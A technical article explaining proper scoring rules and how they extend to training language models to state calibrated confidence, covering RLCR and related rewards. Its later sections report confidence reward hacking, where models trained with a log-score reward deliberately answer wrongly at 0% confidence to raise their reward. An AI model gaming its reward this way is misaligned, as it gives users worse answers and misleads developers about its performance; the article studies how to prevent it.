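# Extending proper scoring rules from probability reports to open-ended text and agent actions

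## What a proper scoring rule guarantees for a probability report

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster says that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.7, the rule calculates a score from that probability and whether it rains. The rule is proper if stating the probability they believe gives forecasters the best score they can expect. Weather services use proper scoring rules to rank forecasters, and experimental economists use them to pay subjects for stating their beliefs. Machine-learning researchers, who call them proper losses, use them to train models.

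The idea began in meteorology. Glenn Brier proposed a squared-error score for weather forecasts in 1950, I. J. Good wrote about a logarithmic one in 1952, and McCarthy sketched a general theory in 1956. Leonard Savage worked out the theory for personal probabilities in a 1971 paper. Its last section is about what goes wrong in practice, and Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes that section at length in the original English. The standard modern treatment is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, first a technical report (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) and then an article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007).

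All of that theory concerns forecasters who report probabilities. A language model mostly produces prose, code or a series of actions, and the rewards used to train it usually score those outputs directly. Extending proper scoring rules means looking for a reward that again gives the truthful output the highest expected score. How much of the guarantee can carry over depends on what it covers for a probability report.

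### Definitions and a worked example

Let Q be the probability distribution that the forecaster believes and P the one they report. Write S(P, x) for the score of report P when outcome x occurs, and S(P, Q) for the expected score, the average of S(P, x) over outcomes with the weights that Q gives them. In the notation of Gneiting and Raftery, the rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

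and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule no report beats the truthful one. Under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse.

For a yes/no event, the report is a single probability r. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is (r − y)², a loss, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

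Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain, the probability they actually hold, is 0.7. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome y, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If they report 0.7, they lose 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it does not, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 1, they lose nothing when it rains and 1 when it does not, for an expected loss of 0.30. If the loss were instead the absolute difference, |r − y|, the expected loss would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do better by overstating their credence.

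| Report (credence 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error (a loss) | Expected log score | Expected zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The last column is the zero-one score, which gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster rated likelier occurs (and splits the point at a tie). It is proper because no report does better than the honest 0.7, but it is not strictly proper because 0.9 and 1 do equally well. A forecaster therefore loses nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

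With credence q, the expected Brier loss of report r is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty of the event, which the report can't change, and the first is zero only at r = q, so the expected loss is lowest when r = q. By contrast, the expected absolute error at credence 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1.

Savage found the general pattern, and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous. For a fixed report r, the expected score is a straight line in the credence q, because it averages S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) with weights q and 1 − q. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report at credence q. Honesty is optimal when the line for each report r touches the curve G at q = r and lies on or below it everywhere else, which makes G convex and the lines its tangents. The scores are then S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r). Any strictly convex G yields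 a strictly proper rule. If G has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one line, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The gap at q between the curve and the tangent for r is the expected score lost by reporting r instead of q. This loss is (r − q)² for the Brier score and, for the log score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

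There are therefore as many proper rules as there are convex curves, and sums of proper rules are also proper. Other operations that seem harmless do not preserve propriety. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score so that 0 means no better than a reference forecast, usually the historical record, and 1 means perfect. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

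### Honest, true and calibrated

Properness is about whether a report is honest, meaning that it matches what the reporter believes. Honesty is different from truth, which requires a statement to match the world, and from calibration. A set of reports is calibrated if the events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

A probability report can be honest, calibrated or informative without being all three. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 is honest whether or not it rains, and one day's weather cannot make "0.7" true or false. A forecaster who quotes the historical frequency of rain every morning is calibrated as long as the climate holds, but tells listeners nothing about the particular day ahead. If the radar has led that forecaster to a different estimate, quoting the historical frequency is also dishonest. Savage, in a passage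 that Sono quotes, imagined a "perfect fool" who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs and to nothing else. The fool may be sincere and is very badly calibrated, but a listener who knew of the habit could identify the outcome every time.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to predict events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that all the available documents support and the probability that the agent's own gathered context supports. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the one the agent states. Strict properness makes closing the reporting gap optimal. It also gives the agent some reason to gather more information, because G is convex and better-informed honest reports therefore score higher on average. For example, the forecaster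 at 0.7 who finds out for certain whether it will rain cuts their expected Brier loss from 0.21 to zero. Whether that gain is worth the effort depends on the size of the stakes, which properness does not determine.

### What has to be in place

The guarantee rests on three conditions that a rain forecast meets so easily that nobody notices them.

The reporter must have a belief about how likely each outcome is, and the outcomes must be defined and mutually exclusive. For "rain tomorrow", someone has to specify what counts as rain, where it must fall, and by when.

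The guarantee also requires an agreed map from each belief to the report that counts as truthful for it. With probability reports the map is trivial, since someone who believes 0.7 should report 0.7. More complicated maps also work if they are explicit. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, treat scoring rules as one case of a wider model, in which an agent with private information t reports t′ and receives a score A(t′, t), and truthfulness means that A(t′, t) never exceeds A(t, t). They also allow the report to be a summary of the belief. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella may only want a yes or a no. Many different beliefs then share one truthful report, but everyone can still tell which report is truthful for a given belief.

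Finally, someone must record an outcome label, the fact or verdict against which the rule scores the report, and the reporter must not be able to affect it. Savage's example was a geologist whose opinion decides whether a company drills a well. If the geologist says there is no oil, nobody drills, and the opinion never meets a test. (A label can also simply be wrong, in which case the rule rewards predicting the label.)

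Prose has no fixed map from credences to truthful reports. If an engineer writes that a bridge "should hold", it is unclear whether that is the truthful sentence for a credence of 0.8, 0.95 or 0.999, or whether leaving the bridge out of the report would have been truthful at 0.5. Without such a map, there is no truthful report for a scoring rule to favour. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024), which builds scoring rules for written peer reviews of homework, restores the map by assuming that on each point the reviewer either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the prior. The truthful review then either states the point, says "I don't know" or skips it. This assumption is reasonable for a student who can point to the faulty line in a proof, but it excludes a forecaster whose credence is 0.7.

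Actions often don't correspond to a clear probability, and the agent can often influence the outcome used to score them. A programmer or coding agent that submits a patch presumably implies that it works, but doesn't say how likely that is. The same agent may also be able to edit the tests that decide whether the patch passed.

All three conditions assume that the reporter wants only to maximize their expected score. Savage doubted that people do. Large payments make an expert think harder, but they also push the expert to report numbers that reflect their attitude to risk. Economists partly address this with the binarized scoring rule, which converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so the curvature of a person's utility for money no longer affects their report. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides by Healy, includes it among the standard methods. Savage also noted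 that experts want to appear worthy of promotion, which differs somewhat from being worthy of it.

Contests also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 0.7, and only the better Brier score wins a prize. If one reports 0.7, the other does better to report 0.71, which has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, than to report 0.7, which guarantees a tie and half the prize. The same problem may well arise in machine training when the reward depends on an output ranking above its rivals, even if the ranking is based on a proper score.

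### Rewards that pay for misreporting

The main reason to extend the property is that the usual rewards lack it, and when the truthful output is not optimal under a reward, some untruthful output scores higher.

The most common reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0. Savage made a similar complaint about school examinations, which he thought "promote confusion between certainty and belief".

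Right-or-wrong training on sampled answers also damages the probabilities inside the model. Suppose a model picks "yes" with probability r, and "yes" is right with probability 0.7. Its expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is 1 minus the absolute-error column in the table above. So this training uses the improper rule from the worked example. *SanSi* (2026), which studies a model that chooses among listed options, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on a similar kind of system, expects the resulting model to be overconfident.

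Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers, is not based on a proper scoring rule either. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which this training left models worse calibrated than they were after pre-training. That result is consistent with the explanation given here but does not prove it, since the training also changes many other things about a model.

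### The optimum and the trained model

Properness determines which report has the highest expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that a training run will produce that report. Even in statistics, the corresponding guarantee is only asymptotic. Gneiting and Raftery say that the parameter with the best average score approaches the true parameter as the number of observations grows. This assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the search finds the maximum.

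Savage observed that an ideal subject would respond to every proper scoring rule in the same way, however small the payments, so any reason to prefer one rule must lie in how real subjects depart from the ideal. A neural network in the middle of training is a real subject in this sense. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives the slope of the expected reward in c as (c − p)h(c), where h is never positive under a proper rule. The expected reward therefore peaks at c = p under every strictly proper rule, but its slope elsewhere depends on the rule. For the Brier score, taken as a reward, h is −2 throughout. For the log score, h is −1/(c(1 − c)), which grows in magnitude without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.7 and c = 0.99 the two slopes are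 about −0.6 and −29, so two training runs with the same optimum can take very different steps.

*SanSi* measures how well calibrated a model becomes when trained with a proper objective. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the option it picked, so confident errors are penalized more and confident successes are rewarded less. If p_a is the probability of option a and c_a is its correctness, averaging the policy gradient over sampled options gives the sum of (c_a − p_a)∇p_a, which is the direction that reduces half the Brier loss. In expectation, training therefore follows a strictly proper rule, up to a constant factor. Training still left expected calibration errors (the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers) of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 over three runs, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079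 for a supervised loss at roughly the same accuracy. On problems slightly different from the training tasks, the error was 0.129, compared with 0.149 for the supervised loss.

Wu and Hartline are more hopeful, and say that training with a proper rule leads to calibrated predictors even when the predictor is not globally optimal. They rely on results by Błasiok and colleagues, which require only that no simple adjustment of the model's stated probabilities would lower its loss by much. This condition is weaker than global optimality, but it can fail if training stops early or the questions shift. When it holds, the model is calibrated but may still ignore useful information, like a forecaster who sees the radar but always reports the historical frequency of rain.

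## Scoring the probabilities a model assigns to texts

A language model shows its users text, but at each step it calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Pre-training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually followed in existing text. This logarithm is the token's log score. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, adding the token scores gives the log score of the whole text.

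The usual way of training language models already applies a strictly proper scoring rule, and it meets the conditions for the guarantee about as well as a rain forecast does. The possible outcomes are the tokens in a fixed vocabulary, the truthful report is the model's own distribution, and the actual outcome is the next token in a document someone else has already written.

The difficulty is that the scoring rule elicits a belief about what people write, which can differ from what is true. Suppose 60% of the pages that discuss a question repeat a myth and 40% correct it. A predictor that gives the myth 60% has an expected log score of −0.67, while one that gives it 10% because it is false scores −1.42. Context can change the best probability to report, since a passage that reads like a medical textbook is less likely to continue with the myth, but the prediction is still scored against what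 someone wrote.

Wu and Hartline describe a related problem in supervised fine-tuning, which applies the log score to example answers. "I don't know" can score below a wrong answer because it rarely appears in the data. They present this as a known problem and don't measure it. For example, if 25% of the example answers to a question make the same mistake and 1% say "I don't know", an accurate predictor gives the mistake a log probability of −1.4 and "I don't know" a log probability of −4.6. The log score works correctly here because it scores the predicted distribution, which is accurate. The problem comes from using the probability of a text as a score for that text. Wu and Hartline also distinguish between scoring a distribution over word sequences and scoring what one text means, and their own method scores meaning.

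### Why the log score

Language modelling long ignored the many other strictly proper rules because of a property called locality. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule local if the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the observed outcome. The Brier score for many outcomes is not local. Written so that higher is better, it is 2p_i − Σp_j², where i is the observed outcome and the sum runs over every possible outcome. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate that sum for whole texts. The log score needs only the 100 probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the observed text.

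Bernardo proved in 1979 that every proper local rule is a logarithm, up to a constant factor and a term the forecaster cannot affect. For smooth rules the argument is short. Let the score be f(p_i), and let q be the forecaster's belief. Honesty is optimal only if moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing at p = q, which means that q_i f′(q_i) must be equal for all outcomes. With three or more outcomes, this can hold for every q only if x f′(x) is constant, and then f is a logarithm. (With two outcomes the condition is empty, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.)

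The log score has no lower bound, so a single text to which the model gave almost no probability can outweigh thousands of good predictions.

### Other rules for token distributions

Shao and colleagues avoided the enormous sum by applying the rule at each token instead of to the whole text. Each prediction then has only as many possible outcomes as the vocabulary has tokens, and the loss adds up the scores along the text. If the rule is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest only when every next-token distribution matches the data. The product of those distributions then matches the distribution over whole texts. The log score is the same whether it is applied token by token or to the whole text. The token-level Brier score is a different rule from the whole-text version but has the same optimum.

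Shao and colleagues tried the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the observed token by the length of the whole probability vector. On two translation datasets and one summarization dataset, models trained from scratch performed best and converged fastest with the log score. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last. They suggest this is because the settings came from earlier work with the log score and because the log score has larger gradients early in training. For example, if a model starts with equal probabilities for 32,000 tokens, the log score's slope in the correct token's logit (its raw value before conversion to a probability) is about 1, while the Brier score's is about 1/16,000.

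The alternatives did better as a second stage of training. When Shao and colleagues trained an English–German model with the log score and switched rules for the final steps, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. For LLaMA-7B, an open language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, both rules gained more than 3 BLEU points on average over the log score. During the English–German fine-tuning, the log score fell sharply while the other scores and BLEU rose. So improving an imperfect model under one rule can make it worse under another, even if both rules share an optimum. The BLEU gains do not show that the probabilities became more accurate, because BLEU measures the quality of the output.

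Shao and colleagues also show how little a strictly proper rule may penalize a misreport. Suppose one of 100 labels is certain to be correct, and a model is trained towards a "smoothed" target that spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over all the labels. If the model ignores the smoothing and puts all its probability on the correct label, its expected log score is minus infinity. Its expected Brier score is 0.8020, compared with 0.8119 for matching the target, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011. All three rules are strictly proper, but the spherical score barely penalizes this misreport.

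Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, use the token-level Brier loss for a different reason. Their models gradually turn random noise into text, working on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. At each position the model predicts token probabilities and averages the tokens' embeddings with those weights. A common loss is the squared distance between this average and the correct token's embedding. This loss elicits only the average, which very different distributions can share, so it is a proper but not strictly proper score for the probabilities. The Brier loss is strictly proper. In the paper's example, two predictions have equal squared distance but half-Brier losses of 0.27 and 0.57. With the same pre-trained models and training budget, the Brier version had lower generative perplexity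 (its text was more predictable to a separate language model) than versions trained with the squared distance or the log score. This again measures the text and not the calibration of the probabilities.

### Scoring a generator from its samples

Sometimes a model's probabilities are unavailable, because a company may offer only the model's outputs or the model may generate text without calculating how likely it was. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, asked whether a proper score is still possible when the judge can only draw samples.

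Squared-error loss becomes improper if we estimate a model's probabilities by drawing several outputs and counting how often each occurs. The counts vary by chance, which adds to the expected loss, and a generator can reduce this variation by producing the common outcomes too often. For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, with ten draws from the generator, the generator with the lowest expected loss produces heads only about 5.6% of the time.

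The remedy is to subtract an estimate of that chance variation. For the Brier score, this takes only two texts drawn from the model and one from the data, however many texts are possible. The model gains a point for each of its draws that equals the data's draw, and loses a point if its own two draws are equal. If the model's distribution is p and the data's is q, the expected score is 2Σp_x q_x − Σp_x². This is highest only when p = q, so the score is strictly proper.

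Frongillo and colleagues also worked out which scores have such a version. The expected score must be a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and the number of draws from the model must be at least the polynomial's degree. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws can reproduce the expected log score, though it is possible if the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution. With one draw from the model, no score is strictly proper, because the expected score is then linear in the model's probabilities.

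The three-draw score is impractical for long texts because it relies on exact matches. Two samples of a hundred tokens almost never coincide, so nearly every trial scores zero. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses distances for training instead. Its model compresses a few tokens, four for instance, into one vector and predicts the next vector, so it has no list of outcomes to assign probabilities to. The model is trained with the energy score, which is the average distance between two of its samples minus twice the average distance from a sample to the vector that actually followed. The distance between samples rewards variety, and without it the model would do best by always producing the same central guess. The distance to the actual vector rewards samples close to the data. The score is strictly proper for the distribution over vectors. The paper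 evaluates the model with BrierLM, a strictly proper measure based on the Brier score that also needs only samples.

A model that scores better on this measure copies its data more faithfully. If 60% of the data repeats the myth, a perfect copy will repeat it 60% of the time.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can score a model on whether its answer was right instead of on what somebody wrote. It also changes how the score depends on the model's probabilities. The model, now called a policy, samples an output y with probability π(y) and receives a reward with average value R(y). Its expected reward is Σπ(y)R(y), which is linear in π, like a score based on a single draw. The optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the output with the highest average reward, or divides it in any way among outputs that tie.

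The right-or-wrong reward in the earlier yes/no example is one such case. If the two answers have a 0.7 and 0.3 chance of being correct, the best policy always gives the first. This is sensible for choosing an answer, since a policy that gave the first answer 70% of the time, matching the credences, would be right only 58% of the time. But the probability of producing the answer no longer indicates how likely it is to be right. Finer grades do not help if the reward still depends only on the output, because the expected reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities.

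In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The objective is then curved, and its maximum can lie between the extremes. If the reference gives the first answer probability ρ, the optimum satisfies

π/(1 − π) = ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp(0.4/β),

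where 0.4 is the difference between the two average rewards. With an even reference and β = 0.2, the odds are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so π is about 88%. This is still not the credence of 70%.

| Credence in the first answer | Optimum at β = 0.2, even reference | Optimum at β = 0.2, reference equal to the credence | β that would yield the credence from an even reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 80% | 0.49 |
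| 0.7 | 88% | 95% | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 99.8% | 0.36 |

No single penalty strength works for all three credences. The third column may matter more, because it describes a model that was calibrated before reinforcement learning. The penalty slows the model's move towards certainty, but the optimum is still overconfident in every row.

### Making the reward depend on the probability

To avoid this linearity, the reward itself has to depend on the policy's probabilities. The *SanSi* reward is correctness minus the probability of the sampled answer, so its policy gradient can follow the Brier loss. This requires training to treat the reward as a fixed number, without differentiating through the subtracted probability. In the example above, training then settles at π = 0.7, whereas directly maximizing the average reward would give 0.6. The guarantee therefore depends on the update rule, and a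 developer who used the same reward with a different optimizer could lose it.

Unlike some common algorithms, the *SanSi* training loop also does not divide each sampled answer's advantage (its reward minus the group average) by the group's standard deviation. With two options, this division would erase the information about how far the stated probability was from the outcome.

The experiment compared this reward with a supervised loss, the sum of the log and Brier losses, on 10,027 test decisions from 59 sources. Accuracy was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with the supervised loss. The calibration errors given earlier, averaged over the three runs, were 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with the supervised loss.

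This is modest evidence for the reward. Both methods are proper, and no run used a plain right-or-wrong reward, so only the mathematics supports the claim that such a reward would ruin the probabilities. Both methods also used the supervised loss for the first 200 of the 1,000 training steps. A small change to the supervised method, applying its loss only to the model's final pass, lowered its calibration error to 0.073. Fitting a single correction factor to labelled data after training lowered the original supervised model's error to 0.026. The reward also made the model worse at recognizing missing evidence. It gave a firm answer to 21.6% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% under the supervised loss.

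*SanSi* chooses from options that the user lists in advance and generates no text. This makes the subtraction meaningful, because each option has one probability that covers everything it stands for. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways. A sentence of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. Subtracting that from a reward of 1 leaves almost exactly 1, so the model is effectively trained on the plain right-or-wrong reward again. A developer would need to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that give the same answer, and there are too many to list, or have the model state its confidence as part of the answer.

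## Scoring an answer together with a stated confidence

The model answers in any wording and adds a number q, its stated probability that the answer is correct. The scoring rule applies only to q, so the many possible wordings of an answer are no longer a problem.

A model that forecasts whether its own answer is right also chooses that answer, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can make the event easier to predict. For example, it can give an answer that is certainly wrong, put its chance of being right at 0%, and make a perfect forecast. The reward therefore has to favour the best available answer as well as an honest confidence in it.

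### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that does both. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of q. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

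p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only at q = p, so the model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That score is p², which rises with p, so the model also scores best by giving its likeliest answer. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 30%. With honestly stated confidence, their expected scores are 0.36 and 0.09. Stating the first answer with certainty lowers its expected score to 0.20.

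As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy always gives the same output to a given question, but here the output includes both an answer and a confidence in it. The policy can produce "Lyon, 60%" every time, and the stated confidence that the answer is Lyon is still only 60%.

Squaring p changes how much the reward increases as the model improves. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.1 in both cases. RLCR ranks answers in the same order as a right-or-wrong reward, but it gives less reward for improving on questions the model will probably get wrong.

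### Why other proper rules can fail

Without the correctness term, the expected reward for honest reporting is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The correctness term must therefore be large enough that a certainly wrong answer never earns a higher expected reward than one that might be right. With the Brier loss, the smallest bonus that ensures this is one point for a correct answer.

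With the log score, a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to answer correctly. A correct answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q, and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If q equals the true chance p of being correct, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is p minus the entropy of p in nats. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success therefore earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns 0. Honest attempts break even at a chance of about 0.65.

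| Chance that the answer is right | Brier loss alone, as a reward | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

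Every entry assumes that the stated confidence is honest. The log column is lowest at p = 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Below that, a slightly better answer lowers the expected reward. Between 0.27 and 0.65, a slightly better answer raises the expected reward, but giving up completely would raise it more.

Giving the most likely answer is optimal if, at every stated confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove this general condition, which also follows from Savage's picture of a curve and its tangents. The curve shows the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p. The tangent at p runs from the reward for a wrong answer with that confidence, at the left end, to the reward for a right one, at the right end, so the curve's slope is the difference between the two rewards. If that difference is never negative, the curve never slopes down, and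 an answer more likely to be right has at least as high an expected reward.

In the paper's notation, the reward is λ for a correct answer minus a proper loss S, and the condition is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. (The last line of the published proof omits λ and has the wrong sign, but the condition is right.) For the Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus for correctness is large enough. With a bonus of 5 points, the expected reward falls as the chance of being correct rises only when that chance is below 0.7%, which is one reason the flaw may not show up in practice.

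### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of the prompts one or both of the relevant paragraphs were missing, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model reasoned, gave its answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence.

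| Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy: right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
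| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Calibration improved in every row, with little loss of accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, because the right-or-wrong reward did not train its models to state a confidence. The researchers asked for one at the end, and nearly all the replies were between 90% and 100%. A stronger baseline was a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, close to RLCR's. It did worse on unfamiliar datasets, with errors of 0.24 and 0.33, and it requires running two large models.

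A model that answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly and always stated 62.1% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's loss was 0.21, a modest improvement. Its confidences do separate right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was confident in answers that contradict each other. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly penalize these contradictions. Weighting each sampled answer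 by its confidence was still more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### Fixing the answer first

Another way to stop a model from choosing easy events is to fix the answer before scoring starts. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a logarithmic reward to the model's confidence in an answer it has already generated. The question and answer are part of the starting state, and the model's only actions are the tokens of the confidence. It can't gain by giving a worse answer, because p is fixed by the time it acts. Like a weather forecaster, it only reports a probability for an event it can't influence, so any strictly proper rule works.

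The drawback is that the reward doesn't train the model to answer better. Training it on confidences may still change its answers, though, because the same network produces both.

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with the Brier loss as the only reward. When they trained on the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to write empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they trained only on the uncertainty analysis and the confidence, with a calibration error of 0.08. RLCR had a lower calibration error of 0.03, perhaps because the accuracy-trained model was a poor starting point.

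### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan and colleagues, calls deliberate failure of this kind confidence reward hacking and identifies which rewards encourage it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is non-hackable if stating honest confidence is optimal and the expected reward for doing so always rises with the chance of being right. A weaker version allows ties. The plain right-or-wrong reward meets the weaker version because it never favours a worse answer, but it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

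The second requirement is necessary because a model can always lower its own chance of success. When the score is correctness plus log score, a model that truthfully states 10% confidence has an expected score of −0.23, while one that truthfully states 20% has an expected score of −0.30. A model with a 20% chance of being correct can therefore raise its expected score by writing gibberish half the time and truthfully stating 10%.

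The paper's theorem gives three conditions for a reward to be at least weakly non-hackable:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, h(c).
- h(c) is never positive.
- f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0.

The first two conditions make honesty optimal. Here h is the function in the slope formula (c − p)h(c), and if it is negative everywhere, the reward is strictly non-hackable. The third condition rules out rewarding failure more than success. Checking it near 0 is enough, because f rises with confidence and g falls.

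This theorem shows that a reward can penalize confident errors without limit and still be safe, although Damani and colleagues described their result as covering bounded scoring rules. One example, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, gives an answer with stated confidence c a score of c if it is correct and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The penalty for an error grows without bound as c approaches 1, but a correct answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one.

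### Evidence of reward hacking

Damani and colleagues first produced the behaviour in an artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicted the next draw or answered "−1", which was never correct. The model trained with correctness plus log score answered "−1" at 0% confidence almost every time, while the one trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%, and they saw no sign of hacking.

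Tan and colleagues found it on real datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on two versions of HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems and compared accuracy under different rewards.

| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all paragraphs | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
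| Modified HotpotQA, both relevant paragraphs | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, one relevant paragraph | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, no relevant paragraph | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
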